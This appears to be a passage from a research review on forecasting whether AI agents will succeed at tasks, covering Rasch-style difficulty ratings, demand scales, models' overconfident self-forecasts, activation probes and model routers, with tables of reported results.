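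Ge and colleagues also treat an agent's ability as the sum of a part for the model and a part for the scaffold. This lets them combine benchmarks that share few agents, because the same models and scaffolds often appear on several benchmarks in different combinations. In a fit to all four benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.6 has an ability of 3.33 and the scaffold Terminus 2 has −0.49, so an agent combining them has an ability of 2.84. GSO tasks that at least one agent solved have an average difficulty of 2.91. The agent's forecast chance of solving a task of that difficulty is 1/(1 + *e*^0.07), or about 48%. With the scaffold ForgeCode, rated at 0.77, the forecast would be 77%.

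Of the 72 scaffolds in the data, 46 appear only once, so the fit cannot separate their contribution well from that of the model they ran with. Adding the model and scaffold ratings assumes that a good scaffold helps every model equally. On held-out results, the sum still predicts almost as well as a separate ability for each agent, with AUCs at most 0.005 lower, but Ge and colleagues warn that the assumption may fail as developers train more models together with their own scaffolds.

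### Accuracy on new tasks

To test the forecasts, Ge and colleagues hid a fifth of the tasks at a time and predicted which agents would solve them. They compared the method with each agent's average success rate and with an oracle, a Rasch model fitted to all the results, including the hidden ones. The table gives the AUC of each. An extra column covers a test in which they hid individual results but kept other agents' results on the same task.

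| | Average success rate | Difficulty predicted from the description | Difficulty from other agents' results | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.939 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.870 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.810 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.925 | 0.932 |

Predictions from the task description beat the average on every benchmark. (The average scores above 0.5 only because it ranks strong agents above weak ones.) On three of the benchmarks, they still fall well short of the oracle, which uses other agents' results on the same task. On SWE-bench Verified, they close a little over half the gap between the average and the oracle.

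The oracle sets too high a standard because it uses the outcomes it is meant to predict. Much of its lead on GSO comes from this, since predicting from other agents' results gives an AUC of only 0.810, not far above the 0.787 from the description.

### What exists before the work starts

The descriptions in this test contain information that a delegator lacks. The embedding includes the reference solution, and Claude Opus 4.6 saw both the solution and the tests that check it when it graded the tasks. The length and complexity of a finished patch are strong clues to how hard it was to find. Using the solution is reasonable when building a benchmark, because it already exists, but an engineer deciding whether to delegate a task doesn't have one.

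To measure how much each source contributes, Ge and colleagues repeated the forecasts using only ratings, without embeddings, and added one source at a time. They kept the 15 most useful ratings at each stage, so the last column differs slightly from the results above.

| | Average success rate | Task statement | + code | + tests | + solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.786 | 0.797 | 0.833 | 0.845 |
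| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.750 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.713 | 0.728 | 0.774 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.789 | 0.796 | 0.797 | 0.799 |

The "+ code" column is the closest to the engineer's position, since she has the fault report and the repository. On SWE-bench Verified, she would keep about three-fifths of the improvement over the agent's average. On Terminal-Bench, she would keep nearly all of it, although in the main experiments the grading model also received the benchmark's own difficulty label (easy, medium or hard). On GSO, ratings based on the statement and the code do slightly worse than the agent's average. A GSO statement contains little more than the function to speed up, and the difficulty lies in finding a faster method.

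Engineers sometimes write an automated test that reproduces a fault before delegating the fix. The test gives the agent a clearer target and may also improve the forecast. On SWE-bench Verified, the tests raised the AUC from 0.797 to 0.833, though the people who wrote them already knew the fix.

The forecasts are even weaker when all the past results come from other benchmarks. The best AUC was 0.696 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 for GSO, compared with baselines of 0.571 and 0.637 and oracles of about 0.91 on both. These predictions again used tests and solutions, so a delegator with a new kind of task should expect less accurate forecasts. Ge and colleagues call such predictions a coarse first estimate.

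### Measuring a new agent with a few tasks

The formula also needs the agent's ability. For a new pairing of a known model with a known scaffold, adding their ratings gave an AUC of 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench. Using each task's average success rate among other agents gave 0.852 and 0.839, and the oracles reached 0.949 and 0.935. These figures are high mainly because the task difficulties were already known, but the difficulties of the engineer's tasks are not.

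A new model has no ability rating yet. Truong and colleagues instead predicted a model's ability from the logarithm of the computing power used to train it, and reached an AUC of 0.82 on models and questions that were both new to the method. But developers of leading models rarely disclose how much computing power they used, so testing the model is usually easier.

Adaptive testing keeps such a test short. It starts from a guess at the agent's ability and picks the task whose result would reveal most about that ability. In the Rasch model, the information from one run is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current forecast of the probability of success. A task with a 50% forecast gives 0.25, and one with a 90% forecast gives only 0.09, because the agent would probably pass it even if its ability were somewhat lower than estimated. After each run, the tester raises the ability estimate for a success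 or lowers it for a failure, then picks a task whose difficulty is near the new estimate.

Ge and colleagues tried this with 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, using the sum of the model and scaffold ratings as the first guess. Before any test, the guess was off by 0.79 units on average. An error that large would turn a true 73% chance of success into a forecast of 55% or 86%, which are on opposite sides of the engineer's threshold. Random task selection, starting without the guess, took about ten runs to become as accurate. The advantage of adaptive testing was largest in the first few runs, and random selection had caught up by about 40 tasks.

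Truong and colleagues report a larger reduction, with adaptive testing needing 53% fewer questions than random testing on average, and up to 86% fewer, to reach the same reliability. But they simulated the test-takers with the Rasch model, so the experiment could not show whether adaptive testing works less well on real AI models, which don't fit the Rasch model exactly. They also found that the method needs a large bank of questions with known difficulties, since a small bank soon runs out of questions at the right level.

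A delegator can afford to run an agent on a few dozen tasks of known difficulty. Ge and colleagues cite a cost of $350 to $500 for a full run of SWE-bench Verified, so 40 of its 500 tasks would cost about $28 to $40. These runs give her an estimate of the agent's ability on that benchmark's scale, which she can use for her own tasks only if she can place them on the same scale.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

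IRT abilities and difficulties also depend on which agents and tasks were used in the fit, so adding new models can change them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by defining difficulty in words. It uses 18 scales for task demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, and understanding what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with a description and three examples for every level. A 19th number measures how hard it is to get the answer by guessing.

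GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people. The researchers then measured each language model separately. For natural science knowledge, for example, they took the questions on which no other demand was higher and plotted the model's success rate against the level of natural science knowledge required. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, which was 4.3 for Llama-3.1-405B. Repeating this for every scale gives an ability profile. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an article on the forum LessWrong that profiles 21 models, notes that a model's scores don't change when researchers add other models to the comparison.

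A profile of several abilities can explain a forecast better than a single ability can. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model exceeds the demands on three scales, but it will probably fail because the task demands level 4 on the second scale and the model has only level 2. An engineer who knows this can look for an agent that is stronger on that scale, or remove the demand by supplying the missing knowledge herself.

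Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each model's success from the 19 numbers. They compared it with a random forest that used word embeddings of the question and with a language model trained to predict success from the full text. The table shows average AUCs over 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained language model |
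|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The ratings matched the trained language model on familiar tasks and clearly beat it on new benchmarks, where the word embeddings were no better than chance. The ratings were also much better calibrated, with an average gap between predicted and observed success of 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.04 and 0.12 for the trained language model. Ge and colleagues also found that ratings beat embeddings on new benchmarks, by 0.02 to 0.03. It seems that a formula based on the details of a text picks up quirks of the benchmarks it was fitted to, while a rating such as "needs multi-step reasoning" means much the same across benchmarks.

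These AUCs are better than they look next to the AUCs for coding agents, because Zhou and colleagues calculated them for one model at a time. A constant forecast would therefore get 0.5. The engineer is in the same position when she has one agent and several tasks.

However, predictions were worse for strong models than on average. On new benchmarks, the AUC was 0.83 for GPT-4o but 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, which answered 84% of all the questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail. Today's models are much stronger than o1, so the scales need harder levels and harder questions to forecast where these models fail.

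The scales were also written for text questions, with few tasks that require a model to act over many steps and respond to what happens. However, one of the 18, "volume", covers the size of a job and is proportional to the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. A forecaster can therefore treat human time as one demand among many and use past results to decide how much weight to give it.

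## Forecasting from the model's own confidence and internal activity

Ratings of a task don't depend on which agent will attempt it. But two models of equal ability can fail on different tasks, perhaps because a particular library appeared often in one model's training data and hardly at all in the other's. No description of the engineer's fault would reveal this difference. Whatever each model learned about the library is stored in some form in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A forecaster who could extract this information might predict failures that nobody could foresee from the task alone.

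The idea goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. The predictions were good and carried over partly to new kinds of question, but they were poorly calibrated there.

Later researchers have obtained the information either by asking the model for a probability of success or by training a simple classifier on its activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it reads the task. Anyone can ask a model for a probability, but reading its activations requires access to its weights, which the developers of the strongest models keep private.

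### Asking for a probability

The engineer's 72% came from the first method. Kaddour and colleagues randomly selected 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical fix changes 107 lines across four files, and had agents built on three models attempt them. For each agent, another instance of the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the agent started or after seeing the finished patch.

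| | Runs that succeeded | Average forecast before | Average estimate after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The paper's best-known figures, 77% predicted and 22% achieved, are Gemini's estimates after the work. Its forecasts beforehand were even further off.

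Most errors were overestimates of the chance of success. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 0.3. Asking several models did not help either. Before work began, all three agreed on the likely outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran a larger test on 1,140 short Python tasks. They turned off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model that reasons first could solve the whole task before stating its forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at assigning higher confidence to the tasks they could solve. Newer and more capable models were not generally better forecasters. Among the Claude models, the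 more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to be better at telling which tasks they could solve, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

More recent models are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with public weights, with two small models on command-line tasks. Each model forecast its own success from the task description alone. On an easier set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the small models by 22 and 38. GLM-5.2's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). Always forecasting 73%, its average success rate, would have scored 0.20 or better.

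A single stated probability may reveal little about a model's chance of success. In one of their examples, from a harder set, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success on a task involving login tokens. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 runs, while Qwen3.5-9B never succeeded.

### Before, during and after the work

All three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work than after it, even though the later estimates drew on more information. The researchers suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The forecast before the work gave a 45% chance of success, because the model might not know the exact name of the setting in the underlying browser engine. A reviewer who saw the patch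 found the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

The differences in AUC are only 0.02 to 0.09, and none is statistically significant with 100 tasks. The paper's abstract on the conference page leaves out this caveat. Estimates made during the run were no more useful. Confidence fell during the run on 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's tasks and 97% of Claude's, but it fell by nearly the same amount in runs that succeeded and runs that failed.

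Forecasts do not always beat reviews. Barkan and colleagues also followed ten models through 499 software repairs and asked them to estimate their chance of success after every tool call. Four of the ten were significantly better at telling successes from failures after submitting their work than at the first step. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a much bigger improvement on deep-research tasks, in which an agent gathers information over many steps to answer a question. Stated confidence had an average AUC of 0.85 at the end, but no measure of confidence exceeded 0.60 halfway through. An agent can usually tell whether it has found a fact it searched for, which may be easier than telling whether a patch has a hidden flaw.

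It is safer to conclude that a model's stated forecast of its success on a coding task is about as informative as its review of its own patch, and that neither is very informative.

### Declining tasks when failure is costly

Overconfidence does no harm if a model still declines the tasks it would fail. Barkan and colleagues tested whether models do this by offering each one a series of nine contracts for Python tasks. Success earned $1, failure cost $1, and declining cost nothing. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered. After each accepted contract, the researchers told the model whether it had succeeded, and all earlier results stayed in its context.

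Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most contracts at first but only about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly all of them and made roughly no profit. No model lowered its average forecast to 50%, even after feedback that it had failed half the time.

Sonnet 3.5 earned more without getting any better at ranking the tasks. The average profit per contract is

½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted).

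A model that accepts every task gets zero from this formula, however well it ranks them. Its ranking starts to help once it declines the tasks it ranks lowest. Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their own forecasts, so the losses came from inflated forecasts rather than risk-seeking. A delegator can correct inflated forecasts if she has past results.

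### What recalibration repairs

A common method of correction is Platt scaling, which passes every forecast *p* through a fitted curve:

*p*′ = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*a* + *b* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)))).

The number *a* moves all the forecasts up or down, and *b* spreads them out or pulls them together. Both come from fitting the curve to past forecasts and outcomes. With the invented values *a* = −1 and *b* = 0.5, the engineer's 72% becomes 37%, and a forecast of 90% becomes 52%. The AUC does not change as long as *b* is positive.

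*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model expected to settle 62% of the 87 conjectures that were clearly stated and still open, but it settled nine (10%). Its forecasts had an AUC of 0.71. The simplest way to recalibrate them is to replace each forecast with the share of problems solved in its group.

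| Original forecast | Problems | Solved | Recalibrated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80% or more | 9 | 3 | 33% |

This cuts the Brier score from 0.351 to 0.084. But always forecasting a 10% chance of success would score 0.093, so almost all of the improvement comes from learning that the model usually fails. The small remaining advantage is also overstated, because the corrected forecasts use the same outcomes they are tested on.

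The ranking is still somewhat useful to a mathematician with time for only a few of these problems, who can start at the top of the list, where a third were solvable, rather than at the bottom, where one in twenty was. But no corrected forecast exceeds 33%, so someone who needs an 81% chance of success would not delegate any of the problems. Recalibration also cannot show which three of the top nine will succeed.

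The same limit applies to GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts for software repairs, which have an AUC of 0.62. If the forecasts for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, perfect recalibration would put nearly all the forecasts between 18% and 55%. The Brier score would fall from 0.33 to about 0.22, only slightly better than a constant forecast's 0.23. An engineer who delegates only when the forecast is above 81% would always give the job to a person.

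A correction fitted to one kind of task may also be slightly wrong for another. When Suvarna and colleagues moved to the harder set of command-line tasks, all three models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell. A correction that removed the average error on the easier set would have left forecasts 2 or 3 percentage points too high on the harder one. The two sets are similar, so a team that moved from command-line work to something quite different should expect a larger error.

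Only new information about the task can improve the ranking, and training can bring out information that simply asking the model does not. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* describes an agent, built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, that states its confidence *c* at every step of a simulated household task. When the run ends, each step receives a reward of 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², or 1 minus its Brier score, where *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

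Discrimination over the first three steps also improved, with AUC rising 0.05 to 0.10 depending on the version of the reward. The trained agent could recognize from its first step which tasks it would fail, before any action had produced feedback. It was much less able to tell good runs from bad runs of the same task, but forecasting before the start does not require this.

### Reading the activations

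A model's internal activity may also contain information about its chance of success that its stated confidence does not reflect. Researchers look for this information with a linear probe. As a model reads a question, each layer of the network represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers, *h*. The probe multiplies each number by a fitted weight and adds up the results, and a high total predicts success. The calculation takes almost no time and requires no written output from the model.

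In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used an especially simple probe. They averaged a model's activations for questions it answered correctly, did the same for questions it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction of success. The score for a new question is how far its activations lie along that direction. They fitted the probe on trivia questions and compared it with the model's stated confidence and with a predictor that uses only the question's text. The table gives the AUCs for their largest model, Llama 3.3 70B.

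| | Trivia | Birth years of notable people | Countries of cities | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Text of the question | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

On factual questions, the activations contain information that is missing from the model's stated confidence. The probe also transfers to new topics better than the text-based predictor. But on mathematics the probe does no better than chance, so the direction it uses seems to reflect whether the model can recall a fact rather than work out an answer.

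### Predicting success on mathematics and code

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on mathematics from probes fitted to mathematics questions. Its method also deals with variation between repeated answers.

They first had the small models answer every question 50 times and the larger GPT-OSS-20B answer every question five times. They recorded the share of correct answers as the model's success rate on that question. They also made a yes-or-no label from five answers, based on whether the most common one was correct. If a model answers 12, 12, 15, 12 and 9, and 12 is right, its success rate is 0.6 but the label is "success". Five answers give only a rough estimate of the success rate. For a question that the model gets right half the time, the typical error is 0.22 with five answers and 0.07 with 50.

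Next, they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, in the fixed formatting that comes between the question and the model's answer. For the yes-or-no label, they fitted

*p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−*w*·*h*),

choosing the weights *w* to match the labels and penalizing large weights, as in ridge regression. They tried every layer of the network and several positions in the formatting, kept the combination that predicted best on questions outside the fit, and used Platt scaling to calibrate the result. Finally, they tested the chosen probe once on held-out questions.

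To compare difficulty for the model with difficulty for people, they used problems from American school mathematics competitions, for which an IRT model had already estimated difficulty from students' results. They fitted one probe to predict this human difficulty and another to predict the model's success rate. The table shows how well each probe worked as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. The first two columns of numbers come from three other sets of mathematics questions.

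| Reasoning | Most common answer correct | AUC of the probe | Rank correlation with model's success rate | Rank correlation with human difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Medium | 91% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| High | 92% | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.83 |

The activations show how hard a problem is for students more clearly than how hard it is for the model. The two kinds of difficulty diverge as the model reasons for longer, because it begins to solve problems that students find hard. It still writes longer reasoning for those problems, even when it solves them reliably. The probe predicted the model's failures better than the human difficulty ratings did at every level of reasoning. Forecasts based on human working time may have the same weakness as those ratings, since they also rely on what people find hard.

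The probe's predictions become less accurate as the model improves with more reasoning. The fall in AUC from 0.78 to 0.64 is partly uncertain, because one of the three sets behind the average has only 30 test questions, and the model failed just two of them with high reasoning. A more flexible probe recovered an AUC of 0.76. However, the rank correlation also fell, on nearly 3,000 questions, and the flexible probe did even worse than the linear one on that measure. The decline is probably because the probe reads the activations before the reasoning starts, and the outcome depends more on the reasoning as it gets longer.

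On programming problems, the probe's advantage over simpler methods was often small. Its AUC was 0.91 for a small coding model, but a predictor based only on which words appear in the problem and how often reached 0.86. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason, the word-based predictor did slightly better than the probe (0.83 against 0.81). Lugoloobi and colleagues also use their probes in a router, which only needs forecasts good enough to choose between models.

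### Whether the information is private

A probe could work even if the model has no special access to its own chances of success, because the activations also represent the question, and any capable model might represent the question's difficulty equally well. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by predicting whether one model would answer correctly, first from its own activations and then from those of a different model reading the same question. If a model holds private information about its chances, its own activations should predict its success better.

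On complete test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage in predicting its success. But the models being compared both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so information about one model's chances usually applied to the other. The researchers therefore looked only at questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. On these, a model's own activations were better in all nine factual comparisons, by about 5%, but still had no advantage on mathematics.

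*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result for models trained to judge answers to exam questions. Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct. The predicting model's strength mattered more than whether it was judging its own answers.

Information from inside the model is therefore useful mainly when success depends on remembering a particular fact, as with the browser setting whose name the model might not know. When success depends on working through a problem, as in much of software engineering, a strong outside model that reads the task may forecast just as well, so an engineer without access to her agent's weights would lose little.

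### From questions to agents

Almost all of this evidence about probes comes from questions that a model answers in one go. An agent's run depends on files it has not yet opened and errors it has not yet encountered, and the activations at the start cannot represent what the model has not read. Success labels also take longer to collect for agents. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues needed only about 160 trivia questions for a fairly good probe and about 2,560 for the best results, but collecting even 160 outcomes from long agent tasks could take days of computing.

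*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) applied probes to agents on coding and database tasks of up to ten turns. A probe of the model's activations at each action reached AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, usually well above predictors that used only the probabilities of the words the model produced. But the probe averaged the activations over the whole run, so it judged finished runs rather than forecasting their outcomes.

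The test closest to the engineer's situation is less encouraging. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) probed an agent's activations on software repairs after its first turn, when it had done almost nothing. A predictor that used only the length of the text so far had an AUC 0.07 higher than the best probe, which used 2,048 activations. The activations almost perfectly encoded which codebase the agent was working on, but a delegator already knows that.

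## Routers that choose which model gets the task

An engineer choosing among several models may not need an accurate probability of success, because she only has to know which model is most likely to succeed. An error that shifts every forecast equally doesn't change which model ranks highest. If the forecasts for two models are 95% and 85% and both are 20 percentage points too high, the first model is still better by 10 points. Misjudging a task's difficulty tends to raise or lower all the forecasts together, so it often does little harm to the comparison.

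When models misjudge their own chances of success by different amounts, comparing their estimates can favor the wrong model. In the software tests by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro was by far the most confident of the three models but succeeded least often. A router that gave each task to the most confident model would have sent nearly all of them to Gemini. Routers therefore usually predict each candidate's success from records of past results instead of using the candidates' own estimates.

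Knowing which model is most likely to succeed is also not enough to decide whether to delegate at all. If the best model has a 60% chance of success and the engineer's threshold is 81%, the task should still go to a person.

### Weighing success against price

The better model often costs more. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, use the standard rule, which is to choose the model with the highest value of

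*p* − λ*c*,

where *p* is the model's predicted chance of success, *c* is its predicted cost and λ is a weight on price. Suppose model A has a 90% chance of success and costs 10, while model B has an 80% chance and costs 1.

| | Chance of success | Cost | Score with λ = 0 | Score with λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

With a weight of zero, the router ignores price and picks A, but with a weight of 0.02 it picks B. The choice switches at a weight of 0.10/9, or about 0.011, where A's extra 10 percentage points of success exactly offset its extra cost of 9.

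The weight λ should be 1/(*V* + *L*), because a success is better than a failure by the value of the finished task, *V*, plus the loss from a failure, *L*. In the engineer's example, λ is 1/160, or about 0.006, so A scores 0.84 and B scores 0.79. She should prefer B only if *V* + *L* is less than 90.

If ability were a single number, as in the Rasch model, the strongest model would have the best chance on every task and a router could only save money. It would use the strong model mainly on tasks of middling difficulty. For example, models with abilities 2 and 1 would succeed 98% and 95% of the time at difficulty −2, 62% and 38% of the time at difficulty 1.5, and almost never at difficulty 6. A router can achieve a higher success rate than the best single model only by finding tasks that the best model fails and another model solves.

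### How routers predict success

Early systems such as FrugalGPT (2023), Hybrid LLM (2024) and RouteLLM (2024) mostly divided work between cheap and expensive models. FrugalGPT tried a cheap model first. Newer routers often choose among ten or more models.

The simplest method is a nearest-neighbour router, which turns each new query into an embedding, finds perhaps 100 past queries with the most similar embeddings, and averages each model's success and cost on them. If model A solved 90 of the 100 and model B solved 80, the router predicts a 90% chance of success for A and 80% for B.

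Other routers train a classifier on the embeddings. Some learn from whether each model's answer was correct and estimate the probability that each candidate will answer correctly. Others learn from people's preferences between two models' answers, often with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a score *s* for the query and sets the chance that people prefer A's answer to 1/(1 + *e*^−(*s*_A − *s*_B)). This is the Rasch formula with the rival model's score in place of the task's difficulty. Preferences are a less direct guide to whether an agent will succeed, because people may like a plausible patch that fails its tests.

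*LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, predicts success from a model's activations while it reads the prompt, a stage called prefill. Unlike most of the probes described earlier, it can use one model's activations to predict another model's success, so an open model can supply forecasts for models whose weights are private. The router must also predict cost before the output length is known, so it uses each model's median output length in the training data.

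### The routing plateau

In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 routers on five collections of queries, with 9 to 112 candidate models. All the routers used the same training and test data. They also calculated the accuracy of an oracle that sees every model's recorded result and picks a model that answered correctly whenever there is one.

When cost was ignored, even the best router on each benchmark was 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points less accurate than the oracle. Design hardly mattered among the leading routers. The top five differed by only 0.22 points on average, and the nearest-neighbour router was among the best on every benchmark.

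Lu and colleagues examined where the gap came from for 12 of the routers. They called a query hard if at most three candidates answered it correctly in the smaller pools, or at most 33 of the 112 models in EmbedLLM. The table gives averages over the 12 routers.

| | Hard queries | Points below oracle on hard queries | Points below oracle on easy queries | Share of total gap from hard queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
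| RouterBench | 13.2% | 51.5 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 8.5% | 65.5 | 5.4 | 53.3% |
| R2-Bench | 16.0% | 52.3 | 4.9 | 68.0% |
| Nine-by-30k | 14.0% | 66.4 | 7.3 | 64.8% |
| EmbedLLM | 43.2% | 57.0 | 10.8 | 80.7% |

Hard queries are a minority on every benchmark but account for 53% to 81% of the gap. On most other queries, almost any strong model is a correct choice.

Lu and colleagues argue that routers learn which models are strong overall but very little about which model will solve a particular query. The routers chose the strongest model far more often than any other, and about as often on hard queries as on the rest. The correct answers to hard queries were spread much more evenly across the models. If only the fifth-best model can solve a query, a router that has learned the overall ranking will probably not choose that model.

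Some pairs of routers disagreed on as many as 70% of queries, but when they disagreed, each router's choice was correct about as often as the other's, so their accuracies stayed close. A model's overall strength is also easy to learn from similar past queries, which explains why the nearest-neighbour method does so well. The trained routers were hardly better at ranking correct models above incorrect ones.

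*LLMRouterBench*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), points to the same explanation. In their test of 20 small models, the leading routers did about as well as always using the best model for each dataset. When at most three of the 20 models had the right answer, two leading routers picked one of those models less than a quarter of the time, compared with at most 15% for random choice. In a separate test of large models, the best routers either raised accuracy by up to 4% over the best single model or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost.

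More training data and better embeddings help routers only slightly. Lu and colleagues increased the training data from about 23,000 queries to 302,000 and used a larger embedding model, which they trained specifically for routing. Together, these changes raised the average accuracy of eight routers by 1.24 points, leaving them 13.3 points below the oracle. The researchers suggest that a router may need to see a model begin its work, because the query alone may not contain enough information to choose the right model.

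### How much of the gap is luck

No router can fully close the gap to the usual oracle, because that oracle picks a model after the results are known. If a model's answers vary between runs, the oracle's score includes lucky successes that nobody could have predicted.

Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, separates the two quantities. Suppose model *m* has success rate *p*_m on a query. A router that must commit to one model can succeed at most max *p*_m of the time, even if it knows every rate exactly. An oracle that counts a success whenever any model happens to succeed reaches

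1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*_M)

if the *M* models' runs are independent. With ten models that each succeed 10% of the time, this is 65%, while the best possible router succeeds 10% of the time. Choosing between these models is pointless because they are all equally good, yet the oracle suggests an enormous opportunity.

The difference is smaller in practice. Using 30 answers per question from each of 11 open models, Chen estimated that the oracle's score exceeds the highest score a router could reach by 0.4 points on school mathematics, 3.5 on competition mathematics and 5.1 on graduate-level science questions.

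It can be larger for agents. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, ran 21 models ten times each on every query in 16 benchmarks. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the best single model succeeded 40.8% of the time. Counting a success if any model solved the task in one run each gave 57.4%, but the estimated limit for a router was only 49.0%. About half of the apparent room for improvement was therefore luck. Most of the researchers work at Martian, a company that sells routing, so they had no obvious reason to make the room look small. (A delegator who ran all 21 models and could recognize a correct result would reach the higher figure, but she would be trying agents instead of forecasting.)

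Repeated runs alone do not remove the problem. If two models each have a 50% chance of solving a task, one may by chance solve it in six runs out of ten and the other in four. Taking the better record gives 60%, which overstates the success rate of both. Fowler and colleagues corrected for this effect, which had raised the Terminal-Bench limit to 50.4%.

Luck does not explain most of the plateau, though. Lu and colleagues collected ten answers from each model on one benchmark and counted a model as correct on a question if most of its answers were right. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so 93% of the gap between the oracle and the best router remained. The check is imperfect because a majority vote treats a model that succeeds 60% of the time as if it always succeeds, and one that succeeds 40% of the time as if it always fails. Still, it suggests that much of the gap reflects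 real differences between models.

How much a router can improve on the best single model depends heavily on the candidate models. In one pool in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), the best model succeeds 96.1% of the time, and an oracle that made the perfect choice for every problem would raise this to an estimated 97.4%. For another pair of models, the oracle's estimated success rate, based on one answer from each model, ranges from 95.2% to 98.0% depending on which answer the researchers keep. That range is wider than the gain a router could achieve. *Routeability Before Routing* (2026) describes the difference between the oracle and the best single model as a ceiling, with no guarantee that a router can learn to reach it.

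### Unfamiliar kinds of task

In all these tests, the routers had trained on queries similar to the test queries. Choosing a model is harder when the task is of a new kind. Torti and colleagues simulated this situation by removing one family of queries at a time, such as school mathematics or common-sense questions, from the training data and then testing the router on that family. Cost aside, no router had a higher success rate than the best single model.

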